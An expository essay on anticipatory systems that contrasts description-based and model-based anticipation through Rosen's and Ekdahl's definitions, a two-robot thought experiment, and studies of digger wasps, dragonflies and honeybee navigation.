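# Following a description and reasoning over a model: two kinds of anticipatory system

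## What an anticipatory system is, and the two kinds

An anticipatory system is one whose actions depend on what it predicts or is prepared for, and not only on what has already happened to it. A driver who slows down before a bend is an anticipatory system, and on most accounts a tree that shuts down for the winter while the days are still warm is one too. The idea comes from theoretical biology, but psychologists and computer scientists also use it. They disagree about how much has to happen inside a system for its behaviour to count as anticipatory.

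The American biologist Robert Rosen gave the subject its standard definition in a book he wrote in 1979 and published in 1985. The second edition, *Anticipatory Systems* (Rosen, 2012), explains that scientists had routinely left anticipation out of their theories because, taken literally, it makes the present depend on the future, and causes have to come before their effects. Rosen resolved this by putting a model inside the system. The model's forecast is about the future but exists in the present, so it can act as a cause in the present. *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems* (Louie, 2010), an introduction by a former student of Rosen's, therefore holds that anticipatory systems do not violate causality.

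Chrisley's *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems* quotes the 1985 definition in full. By this definition, an anticipatory system has a model inside it that forecasts what the system, its surroundings or both will do, and the system can change its state now because of what the model forecasts for later.

Home heating illustrates the definition. Suppose a family wants the living room at 20 degrees by seven in the morning, the room sits at 16 overnight, and the radiators add two degrees an hour. An ordinary thermostat whose day setting begins at seven starts the boiler then, because the room is below the target, and the room reaches 20 at nine. This is feedback, because the correction follows the error. A controller that stores the warming rate can instead calculate that the boiler needs to start at five. The room is still at its night setting of 16 then, so the controller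 is responding to a shortfall it has predicted for seven. In an earlier paper, which Chrisley also quotes, Rosen stressed that the actual stimulus is the prediction rather than the data that went into it.

In symbols, a purely reactive system follows a rule of the form

x(t + 1) = F(x(t)),

where x(t) is its state at time t. An anticipatory system follows

x(t + 1) = F(x(t), p(t + 1)),

where p(t + 1) is the state that the system at present predicts for the next moment. Since p is only a forecast, and may be wrong, the equation lets nothing leak back from the future. Chrisley points out that every anticipation carries two dates, the one it is about and the one on which the system holds it. At midnight the controller may forecast 16 degrees for five o'clock, and at three, after a hard frost, only 14. A system that revises its forecasts does so between those two dates.

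The model also has to run faster than the thing it models, a condition that the symbols don't show but that Soto-Astorga and Letelier state in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*. A controller that needed two hours to compute two hours of warming would produce its prediction too late to use.

A cheaper device is a timer that an installer has set to start the boiler at five every day. On an ordinary morning, nobody could tell its behavior from the controller's. The timer also acts ahead of time, but the installer did the forecasting once and put only the result into the machine.

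Bertil Ekdahl, a computer scientist at the Lund Institute of Technology, drew a similar distinction sixteen years after Rosen's book, in *Anticipation, Induction, and Learning* (2001). He calls a system anticipatory if it can foresee the consequences of an event and act in a way it is adapted for. To do that, it needs some description of its surroundings from which to work out a suitable action. He thinks an algorithmic description is often enough, meaning a set of steps that the system can carry out in order without understanding what they are about. He calls this behaviour description-based. More developed systems also have a model, which he explains as "an intrinsic conception of their surroundings, which they are able to reason about". He calls their anticipation model-based, and he holds that no computer can have such a model.

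Ekdahl's explanation depends mainly on two expressions, "reason about" and "intrinsic". Reasoning should affect behaviour in ways an outsider can look for. It is much harder to check whether a conception is intrinsic to the system that has it.

### Two delivery robots

Imagine an office floor with a southern and a northern corridor, both running east to west. Three short passages join them, at the east end, in the middle and at the west end. A delivery robot leaves the mail room facing north and reaches the east end of the southern corridor. The accounts office is at the west end of the northern corridor.

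One robot carries a list of turns: left, straight, right. It turns left into the southern corridor, goes straight on at the middle passage, turns right at the western one and arrives. Another robot carries a floor plan, stored as a table of which junctions connect, and a program that searches the table for a route. Most mornings the two robots make the same turns in the same order as they deliver the post, so watching them on those mornings would not show which robot has the list and which has the floor plan.

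Then builders close the southern corridor between the middle and the west. The list robot drives up to the barrier, because "straight" is the next item. The plan robot needs a sensor or a message to register the closure. Once it has deleted that stretch from its table, the search returns "left, right, left", one of two remaining routes that are at most as long as the old one. Nobody wrote that route down, and the robot has never driven it.

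Next, the accounts office moves to the east end of the northern corridor. The list robot keeps delivering to the old room until somebody writes it a new list. The plan robot needs one label changed, and then it goes straight ahead on its first trip.

Finally, someone asks how far it is to the kitchen, halfway along the northern corridor, where neither robot has been. The plan robot can compute an answer (two stretches of corridor from the first junction), but the list robot has no information to compute one from.

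These changes suggest two tests of the distinction that work on animals and programs as well as on imaginary robots. They are this report's working tests, not Ekdahl's.

The *revaluation test* changes the value of an outcome and checks whether behaviour changes before the system has tried the old action again. Moving the accounts office is an example, since arriving at the old room is now worth nothing. The plan robot changes course without a failed delivery. The timing matters because a third robot, which kept a score for each turn and lowered it after every wasted trip, would also stop going to the old room, but only after several failed deliveries.

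The *detour test* blocks a path, or opens a new one, and checks whether the system finds a suitable route it has never practised. The route must be unpractised because a long enough list can produce the same behaviour as a plan. An engineer who expected the building work could have added a line to the list: if the way is blocked after the middle passage, go back to it, turn up it, then left. The little office floor has seven stretches of corridor, each either open or closed, which makes 128 possible conditions. A list with 128 entries for each destination would cover them all. On a floor with fifty stretches, the list would need more than a quadrillion entries for each destination, while the plan would need only fifty in total. The detour test is therefore good evidence of a plan only where there are too many possible situations for the designer, evolution or a long training history to have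 supplied the answers in advance.

Failures also need careful interpretation. A system that never registered the closure fails because it lacks a sensor, whatever it has stored. A system with a good plan may still run on habit most of the time because searching takes effort.

### Two readings of "model"

Whether the plan robot has a model of the building depends on what counts as having one. On the *functional reading*, a system has a model if some inner structure can be queried, revised and put to new uses. The junction table meets all of these conditions, so on this reading the robot clearly has a model. On the *semantic reading*, a system has a model only if its inner structure means something to the system itself. The lines on the floor plan stand for corridors to the engineer who drew them, but inside the robot they are pairs of numbers, and the search program would run the same way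 if the pairs recorded airline connections. Someone who holds the semantic reading can accept that the plan robot passes both tests and still say that it follows a description, though a more sophisticated one made up of the table and the instructions for searching it.

Ekdahl's word "intrinsic" suggests the semantic reading, and so does his other work. In his thesis, *Computerized Agents from a Linguistic Perspective* (1997), he treats notions such as belief and intention "from a semantical point of view", and in a later paper, *Computers, Nanotechnology and Mind* (2008), he argues that a machine "cannot contain content". A computer steers the plan robot, so he would have to class that robot with the list robot.

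On Chrisley's functional account, an inner state is an anticipation, as opposed to a memory, if the system uses it as one. If a state makes a person put out a hand in the right shape for catching a ball, it is reasonable to take that state as an anticipation that a ball will come past. Chrisley notes that a stone cannot become an anticipatory system just because somebody decides to see it as one; the prediction has to play a causal part in what the system does next. Chrisley separates this from three further questions: what ties the anticipation to a particular object, what ties it to a particular time, and what fixes its content (for example, that the light will be green and not red). For the plan robot, one can at least begin to answer these. Deleting one entry from the table makes the robot avoid one particular corridor, which is some reason to say that the entry is about that corridor.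 It remains open whether the entry is about the corridor *for the robot*, which is the only question that matters on the semantic reading.

The revaluation and detour tests apply only to the functional reading. A system that passes them probably does more than run through a routine, but the tests give no evidence either way about whether its inner structure means anything to it.

### How far the word stretches

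Rosen applied the term "model-based" far more broadly than Ekdahl did. He thought that much, perhaps most, biological behaviour was model-based, from the molecular level upwards. His daughter Judith Rosen gives an example in her preface to the second edition of his book. Garden centres in western New York sell tropical perennials as annuals. Native plants start to go dormant from mid-August, on cues such as changing day length, but the tropical plants come from places without such a winter and bloom until the first freeze kills them. She takes such mistakes as proof that the plants run on internal predictive models, which have gone wrong because the surroundings no longer match what the models encode.

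The mistakes show that the plant carries some information about its old surroundings, but not that it has a model in Ekdahl's sense, because a robot following a list makes the same sort of mistake. The robot drives up to the barrier for much the same reason that the potted tropical plant flowers into the frost. In Ekdahl's terms, the plant looks description-based.

The computer scientist Dodig-Crnkovic (2026) uses the word most broadly. In *Anticipation, memory, and top-down causation in living systems*, she writes that in living things "the model is the memory". She means that an organism's model of the world is its own physical organisation, as shaped by past encounters, rather than a separate picture. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, carries chemical marks on its receptors that record recent concentrations of a substance, and it can steer towards food by comparing the present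 level with that record. Other bacteria copy pieces of viral DNA into their own genome and use them to recognise the same virus when it returns. Cyanobacteria have a molecular clock that keeps running without outside signals and readies the cell for daylight. Yeast that has survived a mild stress withstands a harsher one better, and so do its descendants for several generations.

Dodig-Crnkovic sets a lower limit on what counts as a model. An organism uses traces of its past to adjust what it does next, whereas a dented metal plate preserves a trace of its past but makes no use of it. Nearly every organism still has a model under this limit, and is therefore anticipatory by Rosen's definition.

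Some of these memories come closer to the functional reading than one might expect. The bacterium's stock of viral DNA is revisable, since a new infection can add to it. But nothing in the account suggests that the cell can use the stock for anything except defence against matching viruses, or that yeast can use its stress memory for something new. Slime moulds are harder to place. They can solve spatial problems without a nervous system, so a detour test on one would at least make sense. Dodig-Crnkovic thinks that nervous systems brought a qualitative change, because they can run "as-if" scenarios of what different actions would lead to and can use the same modelling apparatus for many kinds of problem. Her wide sense of "model" therefore contains nearly the same distinction as the one between the list and the floor plan.

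Soto-Astorga and Letelier also start from Rosen and treat the model as part of the organism's bodily organisation, but they classify today's AI systems, including large language models, as merely reactive. Rosen's definition does not specify what a model must be made of or what its owner must be able to do with it, so some researchers can use it to include a bacterium and others to exclude a chatbot. Riegler (2001) raised a more basic doubt about whether anticipation needs an internal model at all, since the fixed routines of some insects suggest that the organism's organisation may be enough.

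## The digger wasp and the fixed routine

The best-known example of a fixed routine in writing about minds and machines comes from digger wasps of the genus *Sphex*. The female nests alone in a burrow she digs in the ground. She stings a cricket, paralysing it without killing it, then takes it into the burrow, lays her eggs beside it, closes the hole and never returns. The cricket stays fresh until the grubs hatch and feed on it. The wasp is anticipatory in the broad sense because she provides food for grubs that don't exist yet.

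The story is about what the wasp does just before she lays her eggs. She puts the cricket down at the entrance to the burrow, goes in alone as if to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she comes out, finds it and pulls it back to the entrance. Then she puts it down and goes in to inspect the burrow again, although she has only just done so. If the experimenter moves the cricket a second time, she repeats the whole procedure, and in the usual telling this continues for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket.

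### How the wasp became an automaton

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to Jean-Henri Fabre, a French naturalist who published it in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and every time she went down into her burrow without it. He believed that God had created each species together with its behaviour, and that instinct was perfectly adapted to natural conditions but helpless in artificial ones.

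H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells retold the experiment in *The Science of Life* (1931), comparing the wasp's actions to cog-wheels that each set the next one going. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, told the story in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963) and listed their book among his references. He thought the behaviour looked like a set of computer subroutines that start when certain input conditions appear, and he hoped to explain human intelligence in the same mechanical way.

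The philosopher Daniel Dennett first quoted Wooldridge's version in 1973 and kept returning to it for thirty years. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett used the word to describe a fear about free will, that people might be sphexish too, only less obviously. Other philosophers took the wasp's routine as an established fact. Peter Carruthers, for example, wrote in 2004 that the wasp appears to have no conception of the overall goal of the sequence. If that is right, the wasp is a nearly pure case of description-based anticipation.

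### What happened when others moved the prey

Fabre's own results were mixed. Every wasp he tested in his first colony was as persistent as the one whose cricket he moved forty times. In a second colony of the same species, some distance away, the wasps eventually stopped repeating the routine and took the cricket straight in, the first of them after two or three trials. The next day he tested a wasp in yet another place, and it repeated the routine every time. He decided that the quicker wasps were a minority, but did not explain how he knew.

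Keijzer found five later reports of the test, though he doesn't claim his search was exhaustive. The first came from George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who admired Fabre but disagreed with him about how much insects vary. Baerends, a student of the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, did the test with caterpillar-hunting wasps of the genus *Ammophila*, and Walter Teschner followed up Baerends's work. Ribi and Ribi tried it in Australia. Jane Brockmann included it in a five-year study of the great golden digger wasp.

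| Report | Wasp | Repeated inspections | How the trials ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | 40 in one wasp; from two or three in another colony | Some wasps never broke off; others dragged the prey in |
| Peckhams, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp on three days | 4, 4 and 7 | She dragged the prey in each time |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 | The wasps dragged the prey in |
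| Teschner, 1959 | *A. adriaansei* | Up to 20 | The wasps dragged the prey in |
| Teschner, 1959 | *A. sabulosa* | At most 3 or 4 | The wasps dragged the prey in |
| Ribi and Ribi, 1979 | *Sphex cognatus* | "Several" | The wasps dragged the prey in |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | Up to 15, the limit of the procedure | 12 repeated to the end, 10 broke off, 5 gave up looking for the prey, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

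Brockmann's study is the most careful of these. She put the prey at fifteen different spots around the entrance, in random order and two to eight centimetres away, and finally at the spot where the wasp had left it. Twelve wasps inspected the burrow again after every move. The procedure stopped there, so nobody knows how long they would have continued. When Brockmann retested fourteen wasps, four kept repeating the routine and five broke out of it. So even wasps of the same species differ in how long they repeat the routine.

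The repeated visit may also have a use. Teschner noticed that some wasps enter head first, turn round inside and come out head first to seize the prey. For them the visit is a way to turn round, and Fabre's account doesn't make clear whether his wasps did the same. The wasps may also be checking again for parasites. Brockmann thought that they reposition the prey and re-enter because prey easily gets stuck if they pull it in backwards.

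Wells, Huxley and Wells reported the Peckhams' contrary finding in the same paragraph as Fabre's forty trials, but Wooldridge left it out. He also left out Fabre's name, so his readers, mostly engineers and brain scientists, had little chance of tracing the claim. Dennett, Hofstadter and those who followed them then relied on Wooldridge. Keijzer offers two hypotheses about why nobody checked. The first is that the story suited people who wanted to separate animals from human minds as well as people who wanted to explain both as machinery. The second is that the story shows a wasp under an experimenter's complete control, and people may stop seeing something as an agent once someone else controls it.

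A wasp could either repeat the inspection or break off, whether or not she had a model. Baerends described the behaviour as a chain in which each step normally creates the condition for the next. Prey at the entrance leads the wasp to visit the burrow, and the visit leads her to pull the prey in. Moving the prey sends her back to an earlier link, so a simple chain would repeat. But she would break off if each repetition weakened her urge to inspect, which requires no model. A wasp with an excellent model might go on inspecting because a burrow she has left open is worth checking.

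One of Teschner's wasps, number 91, was nesting on a steep slope, and six times her caterpillar slid away before she could turn round and grab it. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, hauled it up above the opening, and braked it with her legs while she turned. This comes closer to the detour test, since the usual method had failed and she found another. However, she may have found the new grip by trial and error, and this is only one observation of one wasp.

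### Nine nests at once

In a 2025 paper in *Current Biology*, Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster examined a much more demanding task in *Ammophila pubescens*, a digger wasp that lives on English heathland. According to the University of Exeter, a mother digs a burrow, stocks it with one paralysed caterpillar, lays an egg on it, covers the entrance and leaves. Two to seven days later she comes back to check the larva. If it is alive, she brings up to eight more caterpillars and then seals the nest for good. Meanwhile, she digs other burrows and feeds other young, so she has several nests at different stages.

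A female can keep track of as many as nine nests. *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp* (Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 study for an average of 4.8 in a sample of 189 females. The nests lie in bare sand, often among hundreds that belong to other females, yet only 1.5 per cent of 1,293 food deliveries (about 19) went to another female's nest. Field and his colleagues replaced the plugs of soil and small stones over the entrances with plugs that other females had made. The magazine Cosmos reports that the mothers found their nests without hesitating, so they probably don't recognise a nest by the smell or look of its plug. The researchers think the mothers rely at least partly on learning where the entrance lies in relation to landmarks.

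Mothers mostly feed their young in order of age, and they don't need to open every nest first to find out which is the eldest. They chose the eldest's nest in 81 per cent of cases. A wasp choosing at random among five nests would be right about 20 per cent of the time. The real chance rate is somewhat higher, because not every nest is due for food at a given moment, but the order is clearly not random. When a larva has died, the mother lays a new egg in the nest and moves that nest to the end of the feeding order.

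The researchers also swapped caterpillars while mothers were preparing their burrows. Mothers that got a larger first caterpillar waited longer before bringing more food, and started other offspring during the delay. In the university's account, Field says wasps can remember what they fed their young. But in the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, the researchers conclude that the mothers returned to assess what the larva needed rather than relying on a memory of the first meal. The evidence that the wasps remember places and feeding order is therefore better than the evidence that they remember the food.

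Oi and colleagues found the same dependence on checking when they offered caterpillars to wasps of this species in Dorset. Just before an inspection, 22 of 25 wasps refused the caterpillar. Just after one, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 accepted. So being in a caring phase was not enough to make a wasp accept food. But some of the wasps' behaviour in the experiment looks quite rigid. Every wasp that was starting to dig a burrow refused the caterpillar, even though she could have stung it and put it by the entrance for later, which the researchers would have counted as accepting it. Of the 33 wasps that had just finished digging, 30 took the caterpillar and laid an egg on it.

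### A place and a timer for each nest

Does any of this require a model? Imagine a small program with one row of data for each nest. The row contains the nest's position among the landmarks, the date of the egg, and a mark that shows whether feeding is finished. The program needs only a few rules:

- Go to the nest with the oldest egg that is due for more food, and inspect it.
- If the larva is dead, lay a new egg and replace the old date with today's.
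- If plenty of food is left, come back later and work on another nest in the meantime.
- Otherwise bring caterpillars, close the nest and mark it as finished.

This program would feed larvae by age. After a death, it would send the nest to the back of the queue because the new egg would have the latest date. It would also wait longer after a large first caterpillar, without storing the caterpillar's size, because the inspection would show that food was left. It would never work out what will happen to a larva that goes hungry. Storing a place and timer for each nest and inspecting the nest's contents are enough to reproduce the main findings.

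The mothers' mistakes suggest that the wasp doesn't store her schedule as neatly as a program with exact dates would. Mothers fed offspring out of order more often when they had more offspring to choose between, or when a death had changed the sequence. Replacing one date in such a program would cause no errors. Perhaps the wasp's old memory of a nest interferes with the new one, or perhaps she remembers the order partly as a sequence and has to rearrange it.

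Such a table is more than the list robot's string of turns. The wasp consults it to choose where to go and revises it when a larva dies, so it meets two of the three conditions on the functional reading. The third condition is that it be used for something new, as when the plan robot combined entries into a route it had never driven. The 2025 experiments did not require the wasp to combine what she knew about different nests, except to compare their ages. Her memory of landmarks might well support new routes, but these experiments did not test for that.

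The caterpillar swap comes fairly close to a revaluation test, since a large first meal makes an early second delivery less valuable. A mother that remembered the meal and understood how long it would last could have adjusted her schedule without looking. The mothers looked, but this doesn't prove that they had to. Field and his colleagues point out that mothers relied on memory where opening the nest would expose the young to parasites, and checked again where the risk was lower. Looking may be the easier and more reliable method. A better test would measure whether a mother postpones the inspection after a large first meal, because before she inspects the nest she has only her memory to rely on.

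### Riegler's objection

So far the choice has been between a simple routine and a richer one, with a model as a possible further step. Riegler, in *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, rejects the step to a model altogether. He thinks anticipation results from the way a system's organisation channels its behaviour, in people as well as in snakes.

The snake is his clearest case, which he takes from the zoologist Sjölander. A hunting snake strikes at its prey by sight, finds it after the strike by smell alone, and then finds the head, which it has to swallow first, by touch alone. A boa or python may be holding the animal in its coils, and so must have plenty of bodily information about where it is, yet it still searches at random by smell. In the terms of the functional reading, information that serves the snake for one purpose is not available to it for another. Using one sense after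 another usually gets the snake a meal, so it never needs to represent a mouse as one object that it can see, smell and feel.

His other case is the greylag goose, which Konrad Lorenz and Tinbergen studied in the 1930s. When an egg rolls out of the nest, the goose pulls it back with her bill and corrects for sideways rolling on uneven ground. The movement prepares for the egg's return, but if someone takes the egg away halfway through, she carries on until her bill reaches the edge of the nest. Fabre's wasp checks more than the goose does, since she notices that the cricket has gone and fetches it.

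Riegler borrows two terms from Daniel Dubois, who wrote on the mathematics of anticipatory systems. *Weak anticipation* is prediction from a model of the system, while *strong anticipation* is built into the system itself and needs no separate model. Riegler thinks animals anticipate in the strong sense. He calls the mechanism *canalisation*, a term he takes from the biologist Conrad Waddington, who pictured a developing embryo as a ball rolling down through branching valleys. After a small push, the ball rolls back to the valley floor. Similarly, once someone sits down on a water chute, its shape will bring her to the pool whether or not she knows where it leads.

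Riegler also proposes a way to program this. In several earlier computer models, the basic unit had three parts: a situation, an action and the expected result. If the result failed to appear, the program corrected the unit. Riegler's units have no expected result, only conditions and actions, and the program runs whichever unit best fits the present situation. Some conditions come in the middle of a sequence and serve as checkpoints. This suits the wasp quite well. "Prey at the entrance" could be such a checkpoint, and she could reach it forty times without representing a stocked burrow.

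Animals with simple routines show that some anticipation works without a model. Riegler needs the *frame problem* to reach his stronger conclusion, that anticipation can't rest on an inner model of the world. Artificial intelligence researchers met this problem when they tried to write down knowledge about the world as logical statements. Suppose a robot considers pulling a trolley into the next room. The trolley will then be in the next room, and so will the parcel on top of it. The colour of the walls and the number of doors will stay the same, and the list of such consequences is endless. A robot that derives them all never moves. If it tries to consider only the relevant ones, it has to sort them from the irrelevant ones, which takes still more computing. Riegler cites Dennett's 1984 paper on the frame problem, which also quotes the story of the wasp.

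The number of possible plans adds to the difficulty. Riegler considers a problem that takes ten decisions, with a hundred possible actions for each. That gives

100^10 = 10^20

sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than three thousand years. Something has to narrow the choice before the search begins, and Riegler's answer is that past success has already carved the channel.

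That is a good reason to expect a lot of routine in any animal, including people, who reuse old solutions even when simpler ones are available. It is a much weaker reason to deny that models exist. The frame problem is worst for a system that tries to describe everything. The office robot's junction table describes almost nothing except which corridors connect. When a corridor closes, one entry changes, and the robot doesn't have to process irrelevant facts such as the colour of the walls. But it also misses relevant facts that the table leaves out, such as a wet floor.

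Riegler's example of the dog has the same weakness. A dog that loses sight of a hare behind a bush can work out from the hare's speed and direction where it will reappear. Riegler says that the dog too is following a channel, because it will wait in the wrong place if the hare escapes through a tunnel. But a dog with a model that lacked the tunnel would make the same mistake. The mistake shows that the dog's information is incomplete, but not whether the dog is following a channel or reasoning over a model.

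### Can evolution supply the model?

Defenders of Rosen also answer that canalisation and models can be compatible, because evolution can build a model into an organism. Suppose that one event, S1, is regularly followed by another, S2. Suppose also that S1 sets off a state M1 inside the organism, and that M1 produces a second state, M2, which starts behaviour suited to S2. If M1 leads to M2 faster than S1 leads to S2, the organism is ready before S2 arrives. Its internal states follow the same order as the external events and run ahead of them, which is what Rosen required of a predictive model. The organism need not have learned that order itself.

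*E. coli* seems to work this way. When it enters a mammal's gut, its surroundings first become warmer and then run short of oxygen. Tagkopoulos and colleagues (2008) imitated this in a bioreactor and found that a rise from 25 to 37°C was enough to make the bacteria turn down genes for respiration with oxygen and turn up genes for respiration without it, before the oxygen had fallen. On the evolutionary account, mutations produced this response to warming, and selection kept it because a drop in oxygen repeatedly followed warming over many generations.

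Mutation is only one possible route. Chemical marks on DNA can pass the effects of a parent's experience to its offspring. This seems to happen in wild radish, where damage by plant-eaters makes the next generation's defences respond more strongly. Individual animals can also learn that one event follows another. If the fast learners in each generation leave more offspring, later generations may come to respond correctly without learning, which biologists call the *Baldwin effect*.

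There is no direct evidence for a model acquired by this last route. In the nearest experiment, Mery and Kawecki (2002) let fruit flies learn which of two fruit-flavoured foods contained bitter quinine, then bred only from eggs laid on the other one. After 45 generations the flies were better at learning to avoid the bitter food. However, the researchers had switched the bitter flavour every generation, so the flies could inherit a better ability to learn but no fixed dislike of orange or pineapple. Keeping the same flavour bitter throughout might show whether the dislike itself can become inborn.

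This answer protects Rosen's definition but gives up a lot. A single bacterium can't revise the link between warmth and lack of oxygen, and there is no sign that it can use the link for anything else. The bacterium resembles the heating timer, except that natural selection set the link instead of an installer. Riegler could accept every fact about the bacterium and still call the link a channel, and no observation of the cell would decide between his term and Rosen's. On the functional reading, the choice of term hardly matters, because the link fails the test of revision either way.

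The disagreement has practical consequences only when an individual can change what it has stored. *Ammophila* inherits its nesting cycle and its refusal to take a caterpillar while it is starting to dig. It cannot inherit the positions of this summer's nests or the order in which it laid the eggs, so it has to learn them and update them when a larva dies.

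## Bees, dragonflies and jumping spiders

The digger wasp updates what she remembers about each nest, but nobody has yet seen her combine those memories to work out something new. Biologists have made stronger claims about other insects and about spiders. They have argued that dragonflies predict where their prey will be, that honeybees use a mental map to find their way home, and that some jumping spiders plan a route before they take it.

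Pezzulo and Castelfranchi (2007), in *The Symbol Detachment Problem*, require more than prediction. They ask how an animal comes to act on its representations instead of directly on the world. They propose that predictions first served to control movements, and that animals later found other uses for them. In their view, a system that only adjusts to its surroundings doesn't have a mind in the full sense. A mind can represent something it can't currently perceive, perhaps because it hasn't happened yet or because the animal merely wants it, and can choose its actions accordingly. This criterion concerns what a representation does, so it belongs with the functional reading.

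### The dragonfly's head

A dragonfly takes about half a second to catch a passing insect, and it succeeds in 83 to 97 per cent of its attempts, according to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* (2016). It flies to where the prey is going to be, not to where it is. That looks like prediction, but a simple feedback rule can produce the same kind of path. If a pursuer keeps seeing its prey in the same direction while the distance shrinks, the two will collide. So the pursuer only needs to turn when that direction starts to change:

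rate of turning = N × rate at which the direction of the prey changes,

where N is a fixed number. Engineers call this *proportional navigation* and use it in guided missiles. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species*, found that it explains the hunting flights of robber flies and killer flies. A fly that follows the rule meets its prey at a point it has never calculated. Dragonfly paths fit the rule as well, but they fit several other guidance rules equally well, so the path alone can't settle what the dragonfly is doing.

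Matteo Mischiati, Anthony Leonardo and their colleagues therefore measured how the head and body turn during the chase. They stuck reflective markers to dragonflies and filmed them at a Howard Hughes Medical Institute research campus as they chased either fruit flies or a bead on pulleys, whose motion the researchers could control exactly. *Nature* published the study, *Internal models direct dragonfly interception steering*, in December 2014.

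The dragonflies rotated their bodies into line with the prey's path and came at it from below. According to the University of Maryland's *Alumnus Matteo Mischiati is lead author of sensorimotor control study in Nature*, most of their manoeuvres did not coincide with any change in the prey's motion. This alone doesn't rule out feedback, because proportional navigation also makes a pursuer turn until the direction to the prey stops changing. The timing of the head movements is better evidence.

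Whenever the dragonfly's body turns, the image of the prey slides across its eyes. As Mischiati, Lin and colleagues, in *Active head control and its role in steering during dragonfly interception flights*, pointed out, a drifting image may therefore come from the dragonfly's own rotation as well as from the prey. To keep the prey centred, the head has to make up for both:

head turn = prey's movement − body turn,

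counting movements to the left as positive. If the prey moves 5 degrees to the left while the body turns 20 degrees to the right, the head has to turn 25 degrees to the left relative to the body.

When a dragonfly's body turned, its head compensated within about 4 milliseconds, which is too fast for a response to anything the eyes had seen, such as the prey's image slipping. Dragonflies use vision to react to unexpected movements, and they need about 50 milliseconds to react when the prey swerves. The researchers concluded that the dragonfly uses a *forward model*, which predicts what a movement command will do to its body, an *inverse model*, which finds the command for a wanted result, and a model of how the prey is moving.

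Perry and Chittka (2019), in *How foresight might support the behavioral flexibility of arthropods*, see this sort of prediction as the root of foresight. An animal that couldn't predict the visual effects of its own movements would mistake every turn of its head for a movement of the world. However, a fixed connection in the nervous system, from "body turns right" to "head turns left", might account for much of this behavior. Such a connection would be about as revisable as the gut bacterium's link between warmth and lack of oxygen. One test would be to fasten a tiny weight to one side of a dragonfly, so that the same command turned its body by a different amount. If the model is revisable, the head should again compensate correctly for the body's turns after some practice. Fruit flies show a hint of such revision, as they respond differently to light after an experimenter clips their wings.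 Perry and Chittka mention this as a sign that flies may be able to evaluate their own ability to fly.

The dragonfly chooses its prey more crudely, by rules that a two-millimetre bead satisfies. Lin and Leonardo (2017), in *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception*, found that it checks whether the combination of an object's apparent size and speed falls in the right range, and that it predicts when the object will pass overhead and times its take-off to match.

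Nearly all of this prediction is about prey that the dragonfly is looking at. The closest the dragonfly comes to representing something absent is in neurons recorded by Wiederman, Fabian and colleagues (2017) in *A predictive focus of gain modulation encodes target trajectories in insect vision*. These neurons become more sensitive just ahead of a target's path, and the sensitive area spreads forward if something hides the target. This may well be an example of the prediction for controlling movement with which Pezzulo and Castelfranchi's account begins, but it doesn't yet meet their criterion.

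### Where a displaced bee goes

A honeybee flying home heads for a hive she can't see, which may be several hundred metres away. Researchers disagree about what she has stored that makes this possible. Psychologists call a representation of how places lie in relation to each other a *cognitive map*, a term Edward Tolman introduced in 1948. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* (2024) explains that most researchers would require at least that the places share a single coordinate system, so that the animal can compute a path between any two of them.

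Insects also have simpler ways to navigate. In *path integration*, an insect keeps adding up the directions and distances it has travelled, which gives it a vector from its nest to its present position. It can also remember views of landmarks and which direction to take when it sees each one again.

Randolf Menzel and his colleagues moved bees to try to find out whether they navigate by these methods or by a map. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) describes the layout used in this example, but the distances here are invented. A bee has had several days to get to know the land around her hive and has learned to visit a feeder 400 metres to the east. As she leaves the feeder with a full crop, an experimenter catches her, carries her in a dark box to a spot 300 metres north of the feeder, and releases her with a small transponder that radar can follow.

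The bee flies 400 metres west, as if nobody had moved her. That would have taken her home from the feeder, but now it takes her to a point 300 metres north of the hive. She searches in widening loops, then flies straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* (2019), which argues for a map, stresses that neither place is visible from where the straight flight begins. Menzel's group thinks that the bee has by then worked out where she is on her map and calculated a course.

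Cruse and Wehner built a simulated insect that does nearly the same without a map. It has a running vector, a stored vector for each food site, and a set of landmarks, each with its own direction. A small network of "motivation" units determines whether the insect is going out or coming home, and which food site it is seeking. Landmarks for the outward trip have no effect on the way home. The simulated insect has no record of the order in which it passes landmarks, and it can't subtract one stored vector from another.

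It can still take shortcuts. Suppose food site A is 300 metres east of the nest and food site B is 400 metres north of it. The simulated ant walks to A and finds nothing there, so the motivation for B takes over. It then steers by

stored vector for B − running vector = (0, 400) − (300, 0) = (−300, 400),

which is a straight line of 500 metres to the northwest, along a route it has never walked. It doesn't need its memory of A, because it has just walked there and the running vector already contains that trip.

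This matters for the detour test because the ant finds a suitable route without practice, but could not have worked it out in the nest, where its running vector is zero. Cruse and Wehner use this to distinguish reactive systems from cognitive ones. A reactive system can use each memory only in the context in which the animal learned it, while a cognitive system can combine separate memories.

The simulated bee also flies west after her release and then searches. When she comes across a landmark she knows from an earlier trip home, she follows the direction stored with it. Cruse and Wehner take the simulation as a reason to do without the map, because it explains the behaviour with fewer assumptions. That is a fair reason to prefer their hypothesis, but it doesn't establish whether real bees navigate without a map. The programmers also switched the simulated bee's memories on and off by hand,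 so the simulation doesn't show how a bee would acquire them.

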